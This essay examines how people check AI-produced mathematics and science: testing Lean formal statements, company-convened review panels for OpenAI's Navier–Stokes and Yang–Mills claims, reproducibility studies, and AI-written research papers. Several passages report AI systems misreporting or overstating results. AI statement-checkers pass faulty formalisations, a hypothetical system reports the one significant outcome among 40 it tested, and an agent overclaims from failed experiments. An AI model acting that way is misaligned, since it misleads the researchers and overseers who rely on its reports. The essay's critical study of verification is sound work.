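A checker has to know both the subject and Lean. For example, someone needs to know Lean to notice that its subtraction stops at 0, and needs to know the subject to see that Corollary 5.4 is weaker than Lech's conjecture. Buzzard says a mathematician who is competent in Lean can usually compare the formal statement with the claim easily. It is much harder to find somebody who can read 5,600 lines of Lean and also knows how to define 26 unusual groups.

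Learning enough Lean to check a formal statement may not take long. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI systems had formalised his research papers correctly. He had little programming experience and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. But he was checking his own papers, so he already knew what each theorem was supposed to mean. A stranger reading an AI-written paper has to work this out from the text, and there may be no human author to ask. Taylor also reports how confident he felt, not how many planted errors he would have caught.

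Taylor also describes "semi-autoformalisation", in which a person guides the definitions and statements and an AI system does the rest. The person can then judge whether the definitions and statements say what is intended, which the kernel cannot check. If nobody knows both the subject and Lean well enough, a subject specialist and a Lean expert can go through the definitions together. The specialist would ask what happens in unusual cases, such as an empty set or a zero, and the Lean expert would know what the code does with them.

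AI systems have a mixed record as statement checkers. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean and had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and thought the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are comments on an online forum, not a systematic audit, but the commenters could read the code, and the errors they describe had passed the AI checks.

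A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on a narrower task. When Bastounis and colleagues asked it about the Navier–Stokes bound, it took about three minutes to set out both inequalities and explain how the arguments differed. They had told it which bound they suspected, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatch unprompted. But it identified the relevant parts of the paper and the code, so a specialist could check its answer against them.

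### Tests for a formal statement

A mathematician checking a definition can test it as well as read it, much as programmers test software by running it on cases where they know the right answer.

The simplest test is to derive known consequences. In the subtraction version of Fermat's Last Theorem, suppose the checker replaces n ≥ 3 with n ≥ 2. The statement should now be false, because 3² + 4² = 5². But Lean calculates 3² − 5² + 4² as 0 + 16, which is not 0, so the counterexample fails. The checker now knows that something is wrong with the statement, even if she hasn't found the error.

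The same approach works for long definitions. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has that many. If someone proves in Lean that the group defined in the code is simple and has 7,920 elements, the definition must be right, however strange it looks. A group theorist who knows no Lean could choose these two facts. Mathlib has vetted definitions of "simple" and of the number of elements, so a Lean user who has never studied sporadic groups could confirm that the code proves both facts. For most definitions, no short list of facts is enough to show that the definition is right, and a wrong one may pass every test anyone thinks of.

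A stronger test is to prove that the statement is equivalent to another formulation. Dividing aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ by cⁿ turns Fermat's equation into xⁿ + yⁿ = 1, where x and y are positive fractions. For every positive integer n, one equation has a solution exactly when the other does. A checker could write the second version in Lean and try to prove this equivalence. The proof would fail for the faulty subtraction version, because at n = 2 that version has no solution, while the equation in fractions has the solution x = 3/5, y = 4/5.

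Someone who tests a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem on particular cases has to include cases like n = 2, where the theorem doesn't hold. Proving the statement equivalent to another version can be uninformative, because in ordinary logic any two true statements imply each other. Once Lean has a proof of the theorem, it can "prove" the theorem equivalent to a faulty version that is also provable, or to 1 + 1 = 2, by proving both. An equivalence is informative only if its proof doesn't use the theorem. It is often better to compare the definitions than the finished theorems, for example by proving that two definitions of a group always give the same group.

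Two people can also formalise the same claim separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If they work independently, they will seldom make the same mistake, so if either version is wrong, the proof will probably fail and show them where to look. This protection is much weaker if the same AI model writes both versions, or if two models were trained on the same code. Both versions might overlook the fact that ℕ includes 0, for example, and Lean would then confirm that the two wrong statements are equivalent.

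## Review panels convened by AI companies

When an AI company owns both the model and the proof, it can choose who checks the statement, who looks for missing credit, and what the public can read in the meantime. OpenAI changed how it made these choices several times in the autumn of 2026. In September it published a solution to a famous problem without naming any outside checker. By late October it was giving results to committees of specialists, one of which withheld a proof from the public for a month.

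### Navier–Stokes: no outside checkers

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The model worked as groups of cooperating agents, with about 10,000 running at once in the group that succeeded. OpenAI says the agents reached the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean. The company published the write-up and code together and said it did not intend to claim the million-dollar prize.

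It named nobody outside the company who had examined either. TechSpot reported that outside mathematicians would review the paper once it was out. Leaving outside review until after publication did little to hinder checking of the formal proof, since outsiders could run the code. But running the code could not reveal the mismatches with the write-up that Hansen's team found a month later, or show whose ideas the proof used.

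A dispute over credit began immediately. The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had released his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Euler equations, widely seen as a step towards Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. He said the model had solved its Euler problem independently using a totally different method, although its solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to theirs.

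OpenAI said that it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but said it thought this unlikely. Buckmaster also complained that OpenAI had first told him the model was given only the problem statement, when a whole team had guided the work. OpenAI's announcement describes much of this guidance, including how staff moved agents between problems and shared the best ideas among them.

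A referee can recognise a borrowed method but can't tell how a model obtained it, because the evidence is in the company's records. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that researchers therefore have to decide whether they can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work. An outside panel with access to OpenAI's prompts and logs might have settled part of the dispute over credit. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but they were rivals in the dispute and could hardly judge it neutrally.

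Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who belonged to neither team. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called these two the heroes of the story and said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Few people are better placed to judge whether a theorem answers the official question, but his comments to a magazine don't establish that he checked the theorem's statement against it. Official bodies were more cautious. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" settled and promised an unhurried review. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (10 September 2026), the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone but wrote only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

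### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, a group of Fields medallists published the open letter "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports 25 signatories, while El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports 27.

In the passages Mint quotes, the signatories argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". They don't argue in these passages that the AI proofs are wrong, but they object that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without writing them up properly or citing others' work. They also point out that it takes willing mathematicians to develop an AI system's ideas and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

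On this view, a company that hired excellent referees and published their verdicts would have solved only the smaller problem of finding errors. It would still need the goodwill of people who could explain the argument and trace its sources. OpenAI's later arrangements make more sense as a response to this complaint than as an attempt to detect errors better.

### An advisory group that does not check proofs

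OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and invited others to join. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have Fields Medals. Srivastava had helped run First Proof, so he knew how much work it takes to check an AI-written proof.

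OpenAI announced an advisory group on mathematics and AI on 21 September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and said in the same post that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), the group would advise on how to review and share results, on professional standards, and on how OpenAI's tools could support research and learning. El Comercio adds that the group may offer advice OpenAI hasn't asked for, but will not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress.

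AGMAI is not a panel of checkers. Its members do not vouch for particular proofs, and they say they have no decision-making power at any company. If OpenAI is said to have "consulted leading mathematicians" about a release, that does not mean any of the nine members had read what was in it.

The group took unusual care to protect its independence. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explained that members receive no money, that the institute provides their legal and technical support, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He had also signed the open letter. He warned that it would be naive to expect AI companies not to bend the group's words for publicity.

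OpenAI's first approach still influenced who ended up in the group, and outsiders can't know whom the company passed over. The group's recommendations are better evidence of its independence. On 29 September it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based partly on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The document opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use, which advisers who wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to put first.

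The rest of the recommendations are for companies that carry on regardless. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI wants the company to do the following before mathematicians have to deal with it:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently
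- have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper
- formalise the proof as far as possible, include a file with which comparator can test it, and state clearly what remains unformalised
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve

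The company should then deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. It should also help pay for the work of understanding them, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money, so that the company doesn't choose the checkers it pays.

AGMAI also wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible, which is hard to combine with careful preparation. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts a week later, many of them unformalised and hard to read. It posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing website, instead of a scholarly repository, with rules for revising and citing them. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the company cited its consultations with AGMAI, while the Association for Human Mathematics accused it of ignoring the group's central premise. OpenAI had not stopped, as the association said,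 but AGMAI had expected that it might not and had itself advised prompt publication.

OpenAI therefore received informed, critical advice from people it didn't pay, and the public could read that advice in full. The consultation added no further checking, and OpenAI could follow only the recommendations it liked and still mention that it had consulted them.

### The three results of 26 October

OpenAI took a different approach for its next announcement. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new results. The experts recommended a different plan for each of three results, and only two of the plans involved a named panel.

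The mathematical result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It limits how long waves can stay sharply focused, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a thin needle. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day. On the experts' advice, OpenAI published both, as it had done with the 722 manuscripts. Anyone could start checking the proof that day, although no specific person had agreed to do so.

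The computer science result was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. It says that the worst-case work grows exponentially with n, meaning that for some positive number δ, no method can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* explains that OpenAI claimed an algorithm that beats every such bound and counts all the solutions instead of just finding one, which is more than a disproof requires.

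OpenAI also published this proof immediately, and asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the work of verifying and explaining it. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999 and had worked on it ever since. Williams had spent years trying to disprove a stronger version. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he says he is on record as not believing it.

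The panel is well chosen because all three members know the problem intimately and came to it with different expectations. A shared verdict from them would be more informative than one from three people who had always expected the hypothesis to fail. Because the proof was public, nobody had to rely on the panel. Hours later Anthropic published its own disproof, also with Lean files, which gave outsiders a second formal statement to compare with OpenAI's. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expected OpenAI's proof to survive, but noted that it still needed a check of its formal statement.

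The panel had less power to check whether the algorithm endangered encryption. This was one of the first things Williams asked OpenAI. Tamindir reports Williams's account that the company had checked and was reasonably confident it did not. Williams relied on the company he was supposed to check for that answer, at least at first.

The third result, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, went to five physicists, and OpenAI did not publish it.

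| Result | Outside experts named | Their role | When outsiders could read the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | None | None | On announcement, 8 September |
| 722 manuscripts | AGMAI | Advice on release | On release, 6 October |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | None | Unnamed experts advised on release | On announcement, 26 October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams | Verify and explain | On announcement, 26 October |
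| Yang–Mills and related theories | Gross, Douglas, Jaffe, Klebanov and Nekrasov | Check, explain and decide on release | First code about 10 November, the rest on 25 November |

OpenAI deserves some credit for naming both panels before they had reported. If a company privately shows a flawed proof to five specialists, each with an independent 30% chance of missing the flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one will approve it. The company could then name only those who approved, and the public would never hear about the others. Announcing the panel in advance prevents this. Outsiders had no such protection in February, when OpenAI relied on unnamed experts for its First Proof answers.

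### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want a proof that the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. The Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", which means roughly that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. It also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and what it called a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the standard theory of known particles.

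David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the committee. He is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Witten had written the official description of the prize problem.

Peter Woit of Columbia University, who had criticised publicity in theoretical physics for years, called this a very weird choice of people. He pointed out that only Jaffe was an expert in rigorously constructing quantum field theories. Physicists normally use such theories without proving that they exist, so a brilliant career in the subject doesn't prepare someone to check hundreds of pages of estimates. It is better preparation for saying what a Yang–Mills theory ought to look like, which was the more important skill because the proof was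 already in Lean.

The members were also asked to explain the result as well as check it. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* described them as a collaboration to "interpret" the result, and OpenAI wanted them to help other scientists understand it. People who have agreed to explain a result may come to hope that it is correct, while a journal referee has no such reason to want a paper to succeed.

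OpenAI gave the committee Lean code and a 1,147-page manuscript in ordinary prose. The members decided to keep both private at first. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, they said that before releasing the proof they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles such as quarks. They were checking whether its definitions and formal statement matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and whether the code agreed with the prose. They hoped to release the code the following week and promised a full day's notice of any release. They set out their rules and procedures in a separate document and did not discuss payment in the statement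 itself.

They kept roughly to this timetable. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the proof established existence. It published about a million lines of Lean but not the manuscript, which the members said they "do not claim to fully understand". This was a candid description of a statement check, in which the members vouched for the theorem's wording but not for the argument behind it.

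Two weeks later, in a statement of 25 November under the same title as before, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that the formal theorem OpenAI originally offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction relies.

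In problems of this kind, a theorem can be too weak because the wrong object satisfies it. Someone might prove that a theory with several required properties exists, then discover that it describes particles that never interact. Physicists already know how to construct such theories. Unlike the sporadic group M₁₁, Yang–Mills theory has no single number that identifies it, so the committee had to decide which further properties would be convincing. Few people outside theoretical physics could have made this decision.

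Noticing missing credit also required specialists. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten told the magazine he thought that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. Someone who didn't know this history could have thought the proof was entirely new, when it extended a long research programme.

These two findings are good evidence that the committee was competent and willing to embarrass the company that chose it, since its members could have reported only that the submission passed.

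### Does the theorem answer the prize question?

Woit read the claim in the released code differently. In the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the standard axioms of quantum field theory. Woit argued that OpenAI had produced exactly this kind of proof and had not established a mass gap or anything comparable.

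A simple example shows what they were excluding. One can approximate space and time with a grid, calculate some quantity on it, and then make the grid finer. Suppose the results are

```
−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, …
```

The values never settle down, but because they all stay between −1 and 1, a standard theorem guarantees that some selection of them converges. Keeping every second value gives a limit of −1 when starting with the first value and 1 when starting with the second. This type of argument, called a compactness argument, shows that a limit exists, but not which one it is or whether it has the properties that made the problem interesting.

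It takes an expert to decide whether the exclusion in the official description applies. The committee's stronger tests may have established properties of the limit, since that is how one would show that the limit is Yang–Mills theory and not something simpler. It is unclear whether they established enough, because Jaffe and Witten gave examples, not a complete list. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the tests showed the theory was Yang–Mills theory, which could be true even if Woit is right about the prize problem. OpenAI had made the bolder claim that its work included a proof of "part of" that problem.

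Who was involved doesn't settle the question. Jaffe helped write the exclusion and sat on the committee, so someone on it probably knew about the exclusion. Witten, the exclusion's other author, called the proof a "very important milestone" but didn't tell Mint that it met the prize's conditions for existence. A short public answer from either of them to Woit's specific objection would be more useful than their general approval.

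Woit's complaint about the other claims was easier to assess. He argued that OpenAI's theory could not be a "completion of the Standard Model" because it had no Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass in that model. The committee had not endorsed that claim or finished assessing the material. For a month, outsiders could read OpenAI's description of the work but not the work itself.

### The argument over the delay

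Soon after the announcement, AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material, in line with its September recommendations. This put AGMAI in public disagreement with another group of experts that OpenAI had approached. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October made a similar complaint about AI companies in general, telling Hindustan Times that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

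Woit thought the delay mainly helped OpenAI, which had already announced a proof that critics could not examine. When the committee said it was satisfied, newspapers reported this under confident headlines before outsiders could read the manuscript. Once the Lean code was public, he saw even less reason to withhold the manuscript, since other groups used AI agents to write explanations from the code within hours. He wanted the committee to release everything and disband.

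Woit also wrote in *Getting Access*, in mid-November, that he had heard of a small group of American theorists arranging preferential access to AI companies' models after a private workshop at KITP. This is hearsay, and he did not say that anyone on the committee was involved. But if a company gives only its friends access to its best models, an expert has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a promise of no payment doesn't remove that interest.

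The committee argued in its defence that it should follow a policy it could apply to anybody. OpenAI had brought it an important claim that the members had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought they had a duty to check the material before distributing it. They thought the weak formal theorem and the missing credit showed that checking before release was useful. Readers would then receive the proof with an account of what it did and did not establish. The members compared this to the practice at arXiv, the online archive for research papers, where moderators hold submissions for a few days.

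The defence has merit. A million lines of Lean with an inadequate theorem at the end could have misled many people, and the sign error in OpenAI's October manuscripts had shown the risk of publishing first. The committee held the code for only about two weeks after the announcement before releasing it. By OpenAI's account, the company had a prose proof by 9 September and waited for the formalisation, so the committee was responsible for only 30 of the 77 days before outsiders could read the manuscript.

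The comparison with arXiv is weaker because, as one of Woit's readers pointed out, arXiv's moderators don't publish a paper's title and abstract while they hold back the paper. The committee's delay would have protected readers much better if OpenAI had also postponed its announcement. The members could also have published the material on 26 October, labelled as unchecked, and still written the same assessment. Readers would have seen the material before the members could warn them, but other specialists might have found the weak theorem sooner, or found something the five members missed. Outsiders checked the Riemann proof in public within about a day, though in that case the formal statement was already in Mathlib.

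By 25 November the members had partly accepted this. They still believed in a short hold, but only for a fixed period, and they wrote that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. They wanted physicists to debate the question, preferably under a professional society, and would not delay anything until then. That day they released all the remaining material as they had received it, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they already knew about. They also promised to publish any further material when it arrived.

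The committee had meanwhile offered to review other people's work on Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions and had received several submissions. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, for instance, had been posting their attempts publicly, including what Woit described as tens of thousands of unchecked pages. The committee left these authors free to publish whenever they liked and promised to publish its assessment of any submission it chose to review. It also planned to recruit more experts. This arrangement lets the members contribute their expertise without controlling who else may examine the work.

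## Checking AI-produced scientific analyses

A program that analyses data can run without an error message, give the same numbers every time, and still answer the wrong question. The computational biologist Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked AI agents to collect genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use to track outbreaks. Even the strongest models didn't consistently fetch the right sequences. According to gentic.news, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, returned between 5 and 106 Ebola sequences instead of 266, and such mistakes moved the estimated origin of an outbreak from 2014 to 1922.

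Rerunning the analysis on the same wrong sequences would give 1922 again. Lean's kernel can reject a false step because the code contains everything the theorem depends on, but the date of an outbreak depends on events that no program can inspect. Luebbert's team found a partial remedy by giving the agents a tool that always carries out the search in the same way, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. But someone had to know which sequences were correct to tell whether the tool worked.

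### The parts of an analysis

Suppose an AI system analyses 20,000 hospital records and reports that a blood-pressure drug speeds recovery, because patients who took it went home two days sooner. The report could be wrong in several places, and different people would be likely to notice each error.

| Part | A possible mistake | Who might notice it | What a computer can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
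| Data | The hospital recorded patients who moved to another ward as having gone home | Someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records | The download, but not the original recording |
| Code | The program counts the day of arrival for some patients and not for others | A programmer | Everything, given the data and the code |
| Choice of model | The comparison ignores age, and younger patients were more likely to get the drug | A statistician who knows something about the disease | Any alternative model that a person specifies |
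| Inference | The system tried 40 outcomes and reported the one that looked significant | A statistician with a complete log of the work | The calculations |
| Interpretation | Patients went home sooner but were no healthier when they left | A doctor | Nothing |

The mistake under "inference" is easy to make and hard to see from outside. If the drug did nothing and the system tested 40 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one significant result. A reviewer who saw only the code for that result would find no error in it.

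*Reproduction* usually means running the same code on the same data, while *replication* means doing the study again with new data. Software companies use the words more loosely. The Scientist reports that early users of Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, asked for a "replication" button, which makes the AI review its own output sceptically. The button noticeably improved accuracy, but it collects no new data, and researchers still had to check the tool's work carefully for mistakes.

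### How far qualified analysts differ

A checker can also find no mistake in an analysis and still have good reason to think that another competent person would have reached a different answer. In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31.

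Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not. Two teams picked at random would have disagreed about this 44% of the time. The teams' results differed partly because they adjusted for different things, such as a player's position or league. There are arguments for and against many of these adjustments, and no program can choose between them.

The analysts' expertise did not readily explain the differences. Neither did the teams' ratings of the quality of one another's analyses, according to the study's summary, reprinted in RealKM's *2018’s top 100 journal articles* (2019). So an editor could not have found the "right" answer by choosing the analysis that the other teams rated highest. Expertise may matter more in other fields. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), a study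 of a technique that uses light to measure brain activity, lists the analysts' experience among the factors that affected the results.

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a larger comparison, using brain scans, in 2020. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how 70 teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether particular brain regions were active. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. On one question 84% of the teams said yes, and on three others about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes, so a reader of only one team's report could easily have seen a minority view.

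Some of this disagreement is avoidable. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) identifies three pitfalls that contributed to it and suggests how analysts can avoid them. But analysts' choices made a difference even in *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, where they worked on simulated brain scans and had fewer options than in a real study. Simulated data are useful for testing checkers because, as with planted errors, the organisers know the true answer and can tell who was wrong as well as who disagreed.

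An AI system could run hundreds of defensible versions of an analysis in the time a team takes to run one. Researchers call running many such versions a *multiverse analysis*. It treats every version as correct, so it can show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices but not which choice was best. A checker who receives only one AI-produced version could reasonably ask for the others.

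### Checking published studies with and without AI

AI systems can also do the checking. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) made the best direct comparison in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce results from published social science articles. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it as they liked, and some had to let AI do the work with as little guidance as possible.

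The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did much better than the AI-led teams. The human-only teams found significantly more major errors than the other two groups, and the AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led teams. The human-only and AI-assisted teams also did better than the AI-led teams at *robustness checks*, which test whether a result holds up under a reasonable change in the analysis.

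Surprisingly, the teams with AI found fewer major errors than the teams without it. They may have spent time on the AI's suggestions instead of reading the code, or checked less carefully once the AI had reproduced the published numbers. Because the teams were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to weaker researchers choosing to use AI.

The final version of *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 37% reproduction rate for AI working autonomously. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this could still be useful where there are too many papers for people to check. The first version appeared in January 2025, so the AI models were at least a generation or two behind those of late 2026. Newer models would probably reproduce more results, but we can't infer from this experiment whether they would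 also help people find major errors.

### AI-written papers before human reviewers

Conference reviewers have already approved a few papers written largely by AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 sent three of its manuscripts to blind reviewers at a machine-learning workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that a major language-technology conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

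Kirgis and colleagues think that getting AI-generated papers accepted at machine learning conferences is weak evidence that a system does good research. Reviewing at these conferences is erratic, as NeurIPS experiments showed by having two committees review the same papers, and reviewers aren't expected to verify every technical detail. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many, and announce only the successes. The AI Scientist-v2 result is easier to interpret because outsiders know three papers were submitted.

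Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access, and rented processors. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a top conference.

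The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering themselves and run hundreds of experiments, but they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data sets and abandoned them too soon. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The failure of six signals doesn't show that all others would fail. The agent had written its code so that others could reproduce every result, but reproducing the failures would not have revealed this flaw in the reasoning.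 The agent's own reviewing program raised much the same objection as Nguyen, and the agent responded to such objections mostly by adding caveats.

Nguyen was an unusually well-informed judge because he and his co-authors had spent months on the same question. They knew which approaches looked promising but failed, and what a useful answer had to achieve. A conference reviewer with a few hours would have had to work this out from the paper.

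The original authors may also have been biased as graders. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they might reasonably prefer the approach they had already taken to the same questions. They were also co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this. Both graders praised the agents' early hypotheses but said these resembled their own first ideas, so the praise is weak evidence that they would have welcomed a different approach.

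The human graders' criticisms are easier to trust than their scores, because another specialist can check whether a conclusion follows from six failed signals. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and logs to allow such checks, except for some material from a paper that is still private. They also had AI reviewers read the drafts. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, but it usually gave a "Weak Reject" when the human graders were much harsher. One outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts. Since neither agent produced a good paper, nobody knows whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised one.

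### The dispute over Claude's enzymes

In biology, a checker may also have to find out what people knew before the AI system started. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, claimed a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to some 3,500 candidates and then to about twenty. An agent noticed a regularly repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for one of the twenty, in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing, has similar repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART.

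The announcement made several claims that need different checkers. The simplest is that the repeats exist and that cells make RNA from them. Anthropic's scientists found the RNA in data from an experiment published in 2022, then put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also produced it. Another laboratory could repeat both steps. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses this RNA.

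It was harder to establish that the system was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen came across the enzymes in 2022 and had studied them since. A company he had advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. He said his group had found the repeats and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 data, but hadn't published the findings. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, which may be true even if Mestre is right.

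In a small field, a specialist's unpublished knowledge may be the only way to discover that someone else made a finding first. A reviewer who searched the published literature might well have agreed with Anthropic, but Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, could disagree because he had been talking to Mestre about the enzymes for years. "Many of us know about these systems," he said.

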